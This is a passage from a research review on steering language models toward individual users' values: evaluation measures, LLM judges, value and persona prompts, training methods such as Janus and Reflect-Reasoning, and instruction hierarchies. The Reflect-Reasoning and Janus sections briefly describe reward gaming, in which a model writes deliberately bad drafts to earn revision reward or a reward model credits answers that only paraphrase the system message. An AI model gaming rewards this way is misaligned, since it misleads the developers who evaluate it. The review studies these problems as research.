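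A stricter test counts how many values end up in exactly the right place. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It gave each agent a new order for five moral values, such as care, loyalty and fairness, that was as far as possible from the agent's usual order. Steering by prompt put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the right place. Steering with a skill, a set of instructions built into the software that runs the agent, put 3.7 in the right place, although that figure uses the best software for each agent. Prompting therefore scored only slightly better than a random shuffle, which puts one value in the right place on average. However, this count understates the effect of prompting because it gives no credit for moving a value closer to its target. In GPT-5.4, for example, the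 prompt moved care from fifth place to second when the target was first.

An answer can also match a profile perfectly and still be bad advice. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge score each answer from 0 to 4 on the intended trait, on whether it follows the instruction, and on fluency, and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2, while the ordinary average would be 3. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score quality separately from alignment, using a second judge to rate how well the reasoning supports the recommendation. Separate scores seem more useful to a developer, who can then see how each gain in alignment affects quality. For methods that offer many trade-offs between rewards, researchers also use hypervolume, which scores the whole set of trade-offs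 at once.

### Survey questions and written answers

Comparing the steered model's scores on a values questionnaire with the user's would take much less work but can give the wrong result, as Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They had eight open models fill in two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. They also measured the probability each model assigned to 520 ready-made replies to real requests for advice and other help. 681 people had already rated how well the replies matched their own thinking, which linked each reply to the values of the people who identified with it.

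The two questionnaires produced similar value rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. One reason is that it is obvious what the questionnaire items measure. For example, the item about having a good time clearly concerns pleasure, so a model can answer all the items about pleasure alike. Rewording the items to hide their purpose made the models' answers less consistent.

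In the same study, telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group shifted its questionnaire scores much as scores differ between groups of real people. The probabilities of the replies showed no such shift. A steering method could therefore pass a survey without changing the model's advice. The replies were ready-made, however, and the models might have written different ones themselves.

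In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, write their own answers to 1,440 questions. They too found that the values in these answers differed from those on the questionnaire. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the written answers of all ten models, while conformity and power each ranked lower in nine. In the study by Song and colleagues, however, power ranked higher in all eight models. Both teams started from the same forty-item questionnaire, so the conflict must come from the models or from how each team measured everyday behaviour, which means that measuring behaviour instead of using a questionnaire doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

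Researchers also disagree about how multiple choice affects a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which models' choices looked close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, and another in which models' alignment with particular cultures became stronger when they could answer freely. In a spot check of GPT-4, five of six free answers took no side, which a forced choice would have hidden. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the apparent similarity between models and people depends on whether the model reasons before it answers and on how its answers are sampled. Two common measures of the distance between models and people were only weakly correlated with each other.

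Some benchmarks mix formats, such as *STEER-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether thirteen models can adopt the outlook of a Reddit community. It covers 30 pairs of contrasting communities, with 5,500 multiple-choice questions and more than 10,000 instruction-response pairs. Multiple-choice questions are adequate for checking whether a model knows what a group thinks, but a developer has to read or score the model's advice to find out whether it will advise a user accordingly, and has to test an agent's actions. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same dilemmas in two formats, as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, its value priorities differed clearly between the two.

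Written answers can also make a test too easy. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to argue for a value, against it, or neither, and checked whether the scores were highest when it argued for the value and lowest when it argued against it. They were for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Nearly every recent model can shift its answers in the requested direction, so testing direction alone no longer separates good steering from mediocre. The amount of change and the side effects are more informative, and a long conversation needs a score at every turn.

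### How far LLM judges agree with people

All these tests of written answers depend on a judge, and people often disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues collected ratings of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 Americans who had first completed a short training. The average rank correlation between two people who rated the same post was only 0.201. GPT-4o's correlation with individual raters was slightly lower, at 0.165. Fine-tuning it on posts that people had agreed about raised this to 0.294, which is higher than the correlation between two people.

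Annotators agree more when the task is simpler. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators chose the main value in short Russian texts, and two people made the same choice 62.4 percent of the time. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked which values were present in a text and whether the text was for or against them. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.75 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between an LLM judge and the human labels was about 0.62. Zhang and colleagues report correlations between 0.735 and 0.804 among three students and two LLM judges. The judges agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. The questions in that study put two named values in open conflict, which probably makes the values easier to spot than in a stranger's post.

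People often defend LLM judges by arguing that they come closer to the average human rating than a single person does. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found this on posts from the same collection, with a typical error of 1.45 for the model and 1.74 for an individual. This supports using a judge to compare two steering methods over thousands of answers, but it is weaker evidence that the judge's ratings will match a particular user's. Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight of the nineteen values, how much people cared about a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. When they adjusted the model's ratings using 25 sample ratings from each reader, the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.334. A judge for personalized advice could be adjusted to the user in the same way.

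Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their own judge against 51 people, who rated values in the advice on a scale from 1 to 6. The correlation was 0.48. When a prompt told the model which two values to put first, people's average rating for those values rose only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62. The researchers did not repeat this check on their strongest system, so it's unclear how much of its larger gain a reader would notice.

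Their second judge, which rated the reasoning, had very low agreement with people (0.21), though people agreed with one another even less (0.10). It also scored steered answers lower than people did, giving the strongest system's reasoning 3.41 out of 5 where people gave it 3.88. The judge and people gave the default answers almost the same scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marks down values it doesn't share, such as power, despite instructions to ignore the position an answer takes.

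Judges also struggle with long profiles. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick which of two answers suited a user's profile. When the profile contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four style preferences, the best model chose correctly less than 75 percent of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 percent. The second figure is inflated because the researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 got right when given just the relevant statements, but the drop is still large. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models tended to choose the style. Without a profile, they favoured long and confident answers. A developer can guard against both problems by giving the judge one value at a time and comparing answers of similar length and tone.

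## Prompting an existing model with value descriptions or personas

Prompting is the cheapest way to steer a model, so it makes sense to try it first. A developer can test a new wording within minutes and use the result as a baseline for more expensive methods, since training is unnecessary if a good prompt already produces the same behavior.

### Wording a value prompt

The shortest prompt only names a value, but names like "security" are ambiguous, so most researchers add a definition. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, took their definitions from Schwartz's descriptions. Their prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions status, prestige and control over people and resources.

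A prompt can express the same value in different ways. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) has templates that give the value a score of 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, present it as part of the model's own profile, or ask the model to answer as if it prioritized the value. Another template shows the model a questionnaire item marked "Strongly agree", as if the model had answered it. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how well a prompt draws out the intended values, which developers could use to choose between wordings.

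A prompt can also state how strongly the user holds each value. In one of their prompts, Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this in words, sorting all nineteen centered questionnaire scores into five labeled bands. Scores above 1.0 became "Strongly prioritize", and scores of −1.0 or below became "Much lower priority". The bands are easy to read but lose detail. The woman with the bicycle workshop scores +1.4 on personal security and +1.1 on achievement, so both get the top label and the prompt no longer shows which she values more. In the VISTA food experiment, exact figures worked better than descriptions in words.

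Developers can also show the model examples of a person's answers and let it infer the values. Yehudai and colleagues compared this with a plain description by giving seven models a values questionnaire that a steered model had already filled in. They then asked the models about charity, helping others, everyday behaviour and personality, and checked whether values were related to behaviour in the same way as in studies of people. A perfect match would score 100. The description scored 59.0 on average, the filled-in questionnaire 41.5, and the two together 55.6, but results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire than with the description (67.6 against 65.6), while Qwen3-235B did much worse (16.8 against 56.4). A developer who has a user's raw answers should probably turn them into sentences, unless a test shows that the model can use them directly.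 However, these results all come from questionnaires, and models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the advice they give.

Even a short value description has side effects. Yehudai and colleagues found that models prompted with security, conformity or tradition agreed with conservative political statements more often than models prompted with self-direction or universalism. People who hold those values show the same pattern on average, but a user who wants cautious career advice from a model hasn't asked for its political answers to change.

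### One value or a whole ranking

Recent models readily put a single value first when instructed to. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person whose whole worldview follows "a single supreme principle", and defined that principle as one of Schwartz's ten values. The chosen value ranked first in all twenty tests, even when it was power, which GPT-5.2 ranked ninth and Qwen3-Max ranked last without the instruction.

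But few users want advice from someone with only one principle. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53 percent of people had no single dominant value. Zhang and colleagues used a milder prompt when they had ten models argue for and against each value. It asked the model to take the side of someone involved in the conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over mass surveillance. On a six-point scale, the score for a value was on average 2.46 points higher when the model argued for it than against it. The gap was largest for power, at 3.20 points, and smallest for security, at 1.58.

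A model can follow a value without describing it favourably. In one study, models asked to assess power and conformity favourably still gave slightly negative assessments on average, scoring −0.06 for power and −0.11 for conformity on a scale from −2 to +2. A user who prioritises power might therefore get the recommendation she wants in a disapproving tone.

Getting a model to follow a whole ranking of values is harder. Dong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt that ranked five moral values with purity first, but its purity score stayed at 6.11. When they supplied the target ranking as a skill in Claude Code, a program that runs the model as an agent, the score rose from 3.50 to 9.17. Both methods use written instructions, so a model that fails to follow a profile in a prompt may still follow it if the developer puts the instructions somewhere else.

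### Selecting two values for each question

For each question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system picks the two values that matter most to that user and leaves most of the others out of the prompt. This avoids asking for a full ranking.

The 1,501 test scenarios cover 132 pairs of values, with about twelve for each pair. Each scenario is a first-person account that ends with an open request for advice, and language models checked that neither side was presented more persuasively. The users were the 152 survey respondents with unusually varied profiles.

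When a question comes in, a classifier (a language model with a fixed set of labels) rates the relevance of each of the nineteen values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then computes

priority for this question = profile score × relevance

and steers toward the two values with the highest results. If every relevance rating is 0, as it might be for a question about converting miles to kilometres, the system doesn't steer at all. The table shows how this could work for the woman's question about resigning, with made-up numbers.

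| Value | Her profile score | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | +1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Achievement | +1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Care for nature | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom of action | −0.3 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Stimulation | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The prompt would tell the model that she strongly values personal security and achievement. It would also list freedom of action and stimulation, which are relevant to her question, as lower priorities because her scores for them are negative. It would leave out care for nature, which is not relevant here, even though she values it more than achievement. If she later asked whether to fly or take the train to a bicycle fair, care for nature would probably come first.

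The formula goes wrong when a question raises fewer than two values that the user holds above her average. An irrelevant value has a priority of zero, which is higher than any negative priority, so it would take second place. Removing irrelevant values before picking the top two would fix this.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this prompt with three baselines and with two methods that change the model internally. Activation steering adds a vector for each selected value, while the other method uses adapters they trained on about 137 pairs of answers per value. With the first adapters, the model gave curt advice that ignored the trade-offs, because the training answers were short. The researchers fixed this by having GPT-4o expand the answers before training. The experiments cost roughly $900 in all, so a small team could afford even the more elaborate methods.

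Each personalized method answered 132 scenarios not used in training, once for each of the 152 users, for a total of 20,064 answers per method. Rank correlation and divergence compared the values in each answer with the user's profile, and an LLM judge scored logical quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
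| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

The prompt with selected values matched the users' profiles about as well as the adapters alone. Without any training, it achieved about 62 percent of the best system's improvement in rank correlation. Combining it with either internal method helped a good deal, so on this model the prompt and the internal methods seem to have partly different effects.

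On Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the internal methods added less to prompting. The correlation was 0.096 without steering, 0.541 with selected values in the prompt and 0.593 when adapters were added. Adding activation steering to the prompt instead raised the correlation only to 0.543 and cut logical quality from 3.49 to 2.74, although the researchers had not tuned it as carefully for Qwen. They suggest that Qwen already follows explicit instructions better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they could test only prompts, the correlation was 0.064 without steering, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values. Prompting with selected values therefore beat prompting with the full profile on all three models. None of them was a frontier model, so the size of the advantage on today's best models is unknown.

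The fall in logical quality partly reflects real mistakes. In the example about a residency to document street vendors, the model with selected values and activation steering warned that the residency might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, then recommended taking the residency. But the judge's scores probably overstate the fall, since people marked steered answers down much less. They rated answers from the selected-value prompt 4.04 and default answers 4.10.

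People also noticed less steering than the correlations suggest. The selected-value prompt raised their ratings of the target values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale, about a sixth of the gap between their ratings of target and irrelevant values in the default answers. Ratings of the other values hardly moved, which suggests few side effects. A small average change could still include some complete reversals, as in the residency example, so reporting the share of recommendations that change alongside either measure would help developers.

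### Why two values can work better than nineteen

The full profile contains everything in the selected-value prompt except the judgment about what is relevant, and the models in these tests often made that judgment badly. Judges also struggle with long profiles, and reasoning only partly helps. Ghate and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason before choosing an answer raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini when it had information about the user's values, and by 2 to 4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

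Extra values can also make answers worse, because the model may misread them. In the residency example, the full profile included "face" (one's public image). Llama's answer referred to "face-to-face relationships" as one of the user's lower priorities, apparently because the model misread the label. The answer also listed the user's top values by name, although the prompt prohibited this.

When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the list of lower-priority values from their selected-value prompt, the rank correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full profile's result. Prompting with two well-chosen values therefore worked about as well as prompting with all nineteen, and it worked better only when the prompt also identified the lower-priority values. The selected-value prompt also explicitly tells the model to rank one set of values above the other, whereas the full profile only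 sorts them into bands. Some of the advantage may come from that clearer instruction. A developer could test this by adding the instruction to the full profile.

For the woman's question, "she values security" is probably a weaker prompt than "she values security more than freedom of action". The first lets the model praise independence as well, which it tends to do when the prompt doesn't require a choice.

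### Personas and caricature

A persona prompt describes a person and lets the model infer that person's values. It may give only a few demographic facts or a whole life story. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, adding demographic facts barely helped Llama and made the match slightly worse on Qwen, where it fell from 0.096 to 0.083.

Persona prompts do worst with people whose views are unusual for their group. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about power grid stability. The researchers built personas from American survey respondents, many of whom held unexpected views, and asked three small models to predict their answers. With only a persona in the prompt, the models were right 27 to 29 percent of the time. On political questions,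 all three scored exactly 13.8 percent, which suggests that they gave the same answers regardless of persona. The researchers' own method, which trains extra components to preserve the persona, reached 38 to 41 percent, still too low to be a good basis for personal advice.

The stereotype can even replace what the prompt asks for. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models gave a persona the typical attitudes of its demographic group instead of the position the researchers had specified. In other experiments it reviews, an assigned identity changed how the model responded to evidence. This second effect is more worrying in an adviser, because the woman may want advice that puts security first, but she doesn't want the model to misjudge the odds that her workshop will fail.

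Personas can still become caricatures when a description of someone's character replaces a demographic label. In the simulated social networks of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), the personas' instructions polarized the network more than their demographic labels did. A prompt about values can cause the same problem if it describes a person who cares only about those values.

Evidence is mixed on whether fuller persona descriptions help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. They measured how far apart the personas were in the model's activations. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions grew, meaning the model represented the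 more detailed personas as more alike. In marketing tests, personas with just an age and a gender predicted behaviour correctly 61.8 percent of the time. The figure was 52.7 percent for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7 percent for those written by experts.

Other researchers have found that detail helps. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic personas brought the spread of simulated personalities closer to that of real people. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer life stories improved accuracy on a test of social attitudes. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes models that used interview transcripts to reproduce individuals' survey answers nearly as consistently as those people did when they retook the survey.

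These results may be compatible, because the studies used different kinds of detail and measured different things. A model can produce a realistic spread of personalities across a simulated population without getting any one person right. A customer profile describes a type, so each added detail could be wrong about the individual. An interview records what one person said, so a longer one gives the model more true information about that person. An interview also takes much more of the user's time than a questionnaire, and the model still has to find the few passages relevant to the user's question.

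## Training a model to follow value descriptions in its system message

A model can respond to a prompt only in ways it has already learned. Developers of open models have often paired every training example with the same system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Because that message never changes, it doesn't help the model predict the right answer, and the model can learn to ignore it. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why open models did badly when tested with a user's preferences in the system message. They trained a model on several system messages for the same question, each with its own good answer, so that the model had to use the message to produce the right one.

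Training that always favours the same values can make a model less likely to follow a prompt that asks for different ones. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered one action that suited one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism, and one that suited the opposite side, and the researchers always marked the same side as correct. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt mentioned no values. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the other side. This shift happened more slowly in written answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

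In most of these failures, the models also could no longer tell which answer expressed the opposing value. The researchers then trained Llama models that had almost entirely lost both abilities, using only questions that asked which answer matched which value. Both abilities rose above 90 percent, and the models largely kept their trained default. Some of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. Still, the result suggests that a company could keep a cautious default and also serve a user who wants independence, if its training covers both values. Commercial models are trained on a much more mixed signal, so we can't infer from this experiment how much of these abilities they have lost.

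### Building Janus

Lee and colleagues named their model Janus and its training data the Multifaceted Collection. They started with 1.27 million instructions from five public datasets. After removing duplicates, taking a sample, and dropping instructions that already gave the model a role, they had 65,653 left.

Next, they wrote 107 preferences by hand and sorted them into 18 subdimensions of four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo used these as examples to write three sets of new preferences to suit each instruction, with one preference from each dimension in every set. The finished collection has 6,027 subdimensions and 797,904 preferences.

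GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set of four preferences into a system message about a paragraph long and wrote an answer that followed it. For the woman with the bicycle workshop, one message might ask for plain language, no assumed knowledge of business, practical steps and frankness about risk. Another might ask for a lively tone, an expert reader, original ideas and respect for her ambitions. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on nearly 197,000 combinations of system message and answer.

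They also tried preference training. The rejected answer was one that GPT-4 Turbo had written to the same question under a different system message. If the message specifies plain language and practical steps, the answer written for that message is preferred and the lively answer for experts is rejected. In the DPO formula, r₊ and r₋ now compare the probabilities of the two answers given both the message and the question. Because the same model wrote both answers, they should be about equally good and differ mainly in which message they fit. The pairs therefore meet the condition suggested by Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, that paired answers must differ on whatever the developer wants to train.

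Each question supplied only one such pair. A stricter design would use all three messages in turn, so that every answer is preferred under its own message and rejected under the others. A model that ignored the message would then gain nothing. Even with one pair per question, DPO raised the average score from 4.14 to 4.24 out of 5 for a version of Janus fine-tuned on a third of the data.

The same pairs can train a reward model, but Lee and colleagues found that this model could give high scores to answers that only paraphrased the system message. Further training on ordinary helpfulness data prevented this. Developers who train on value descriptions should watch for the same problem. For example, an answer to a user who values security can mention security in every paragraph and still recommend resigning from a job.

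### Testing Janus on unseen messages

The test paired each of 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks with three new system messages. The researchers removed 24 poor items, leaving 921 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers to all of them, while student judges compared Janus with three other models on one system message per instruction.

| Opponent | Janus better (%) | Opponent better (%) | Janus won or tied (%) |
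|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.8 | 12.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.0 | 19.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4 | 37.5 | 27.3 | 66.4 |

Judges could also call both answers good or both poor, and only the "both good" verdicts seem to count as ties in the last column. Without ties, Janus won 57.9 percent of about 200 comparisons with GPT-4, with a margin of error of roughly seven points. This was a striking result for a model of that size in 2024, although every model in the table is now obsolete.

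It is less clear that Janus won by following the system message. The researchers also scored models that never saw the message.

| Model | Score without the message | Score with the message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.78 | 3.93 | 1.16 |
| Janus | 3.88 | 4.17 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.06 | 4.35 | 0.29 |

Janus scored almost as well without the user's preferences in its system message as Mistral did with them. The test therefore seems to reward detailed, well-organized answers whether or not they suit the user. Adding the preferences also raised Mistral's score the most, though Mistral had more room to improve.

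Another comparison separates the effects of the answers and the messages. Mistral 7B scored 3.88 after training on generally helpful answers with no system message, and 3.83 with a generic one. This small difference is weak evidence that generic messages teach a model to ignore others. Training on the tailored answers gave 4.01 when their messages were hidden during training and 4.17 when they were shown. About half of the improvement over 3.88 therefore came from imitating GPT-4 Turbo's tailored answers alone.

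GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers, test messages, reference answers and scoring rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and it also scored the responses. The student judges used the same rubrics and reference answers. When students checked this material, they rated 70 percent of the reference answers as good and said another 23.7 percent answered the question but didn't follow the system message. They also found 22.8 percent of the rubrics inadequate. Since the researchers removed only 24 of 945 items, many flawed ones must have stayed in the test.

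The bigger problem for value profiles is that most of these preferences concern style. The hand-written list includes "formal", "bullet points" and "step-by-step", and it classes even "adventurousness", "liberalism" and "altruistic" as tone of voice. A model trained this way might adopt an adventurous tone but still tell the woman to keep her job. The method would probably suit value profiles better if each message ranked two conflicting values and the answers recommended different things.

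### Errors caused by preferences

A model that pays more attention to preferences can also make more mistakes. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models factual questions along with a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise answers. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly without the preference. A model failed if its answer became wrong or didn't respect the preference. GPT-4.1 failed 5 percent of the time and Janus 34 percent, the worst result in the test. Janus disregarded the preference in 16 percent of cases, about eight percentage points more than the ordinary version of Mistral 7B.

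Adding irrelevant preferences increased Janus's rate of wrong answers by 20 percent but had little effect on the other models' rates. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preference in Janus's training data to suit the question, so the data rarely included one that Janus should ignore, which may explain the difference. A value profile always contains values that are irrelevant to the current question, so training examples should include some irrelevant values too.

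Okite and colleagues reduced the errors by having one model answer without seeing the preferences and a second model edit the answer to fit them. The failure rate fell from 26.1 to 18.9 percent for Mixtral 8x7B and from 20.9 to 18.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. This method makes sense for factual questions, whose answers shouldn't depend on the user, but it is less suitable for advice, where the user's values should determine the recommendation from the start.

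Janus's data has remained useful for other methods. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, used the preference pairs to train a small add-on that scores each possible next word, or part of a word, and left the main model unchanged. From the main model's most likely candidates, the system picks the one with the highest value of

ℓ + λᵣr + λ꜀Δ

where ℓ is the main model's own score for the candidate and r is the add-on's score for how well it fits the system message. Δ is how much the system message raised ℓ compared with a neutral message, and the two λs set the strength of each correction. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the Janus test rose from 3.91 to 4.32. The training and test data have the same origin, though, so this result has the same weaknesses as the original one.

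### Reinforcement learning on principles and rubrics

Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward answers a model writes itself, instead of giving it answers to imitate. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that this steered models more effectively than asking them to reason first or fine-tuning them on written explanations. But the method needs labelled examples from the right domain, and repeating the experiments would take an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

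*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow changing lists of principles. The models draft an answer, critique the draft against the principles in the system message, and revise it if necessary. In the first stage of training, they learn this format from critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. Each example has 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a set of 125 that came from ordinary people.

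In the second stage, the model writes its own drafts and revisions and is rewarded based on an LLM judge's comparisons. The judge compares each revision with its draft, and each draft with what the untrained model would have written. Without the second comparison, the model could get rewards by writing a bad draft and then fixing it. The reward also includes penalties for breaking the format and writing too much.

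Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 new principles. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with the untrained versions given only a system message. The trained models won 66.8 to 86.9 percent of comparisons with untrained versions prompted to draft, criticize and revise their answers. In a smaller check of one model that also included medical and financial questions, people preferred the trained version in 85.1 percent of 158 comparisons with these two alternatives. Results varied more on financial questions, where the trained Mistral 7B won 51.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained version given only a system message, no better than chance.

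Much of the benefit came from the second stage. For Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, the win rate against a system message was 78.2 percent after the first stage and 94.7 percent after both. With the untrained Tulu as the judge during training, the win rate after both stages was still 89.2 percent, so the second stage also helps without a stronger model as judge.

The trained models outperformed the prompted ones partly because they revised more often. On questions where both the trained and prompted versions revised, the two trained Olmo models, from another open family, no longer had a clear lead. The trained models wrote about six times as much text as a model with a plain system message, mostly in the critiques. Their final answers were twice as long as those of the models prompted to revise, but the win rates held up when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

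This is better evidence than Janus's that a model can learn to follow instructions it has never seen, but the principles are still generic, such as "generate responses that are friendly". Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no explicit way to specify which principle takes priority, which is the main thing a value profile records. A developer could write "put security before independence" as a principle, but would have to test whether the model applies it consistently.

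*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the reward around the individual user. Its rubric gives up to five points for personal details that improve an answer and subtracts up to five for adding irrelevant ones. An answer about income tax would lose points for mentioning the woman's love of bicycles. Overusing preferences hurt Janus, and this penalty directly discourages it.

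A single score for a whole answer doesn't indicate which parts to change. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses this with a teacher model and a student model. Both receive the question and the user's profile, but only the teacher receives a list of points that this user would want the answer to cover. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each successive word toward the teacher's. The student therefore has to learn to infer the listed points from the profile.

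Someone still has to supply the rubric. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) learns one from a person's past responses by looking for criteria that distinguish those responses from AI imitations. Such criteria could easily describe how the person writes and leave out what they value. Learned rubrics can also go out of date. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) uses them to train a model to decide what to remember about 20 simulated users. Personal rubrics lowered performance by 4.4 points for users who interacted often and whose preferences changed a lot, possibly because their preferences changed before the system had enough evidence to keep up.

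Later training can also weaken a model's response to its system message. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that rewarding models for correct answers can make them less faithful to an assigned persona. For example, such a model may give a standard solution to a maths problem when asked to answer like a kindergartener. Developers should therefore test value steering again after any further training, even training unrelated to values.

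### When the developer and the user ask for different values

The developer usually writes the system message, so it may express values that the user doesn't share. Suppose the woman uses a bank's advice service whose system message says to put financial security first. She writes that she cares more about independence and wants advice on that basis. Developers increasingly train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message overrides the user's message when the two conflict. A model trained this way would give her cautious advice.

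*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) traces this training back to 2024, when researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. OpenAI later trained its open model gpt-oss to put system instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) based its training data on system messages from two public collections of custom chatbots. Training on these realistic examples improved compliance considerably, but the models still did not follow their system messages reliably.

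Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about such conflicts before answering. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user wants a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal with no special formatting. The model should provide the plan with the highlighting. A program counts the highlighted sections and assigns the reward, so no judge is needed. The dataset has 7,192 examples, half of them with conflicts. The table shows scores on a separate test of conflicting instructions.

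| Model | Reasoning only (%) | Told that the system message comes first (%) | Trained on conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evidence that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little. This may not hold for newer models, since the most recent one in the table got nearly all of its improvement from a short statement of the rule.

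The type of conflict in the training data also matters. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) covers cases where following either instruction means processing the other as text. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user asks the model to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. DPO on 9,544 such examples raised the rate at which models resisted the lower-ranked instruction by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B.

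Without this kind of training, a model may follow the user instead of the system message when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in JSON. When given only one instruction, every model complied at least 94 percent of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged across models from 10 percent, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96 percent.

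To test whether models follow an instruction more often because it is in the system message, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 points more often when it came from the system message, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered this same Llama model with profiles in the system message, but their questions didn't tell it which value to put first, so their results don't show what would happen if a user contradicted the profile.

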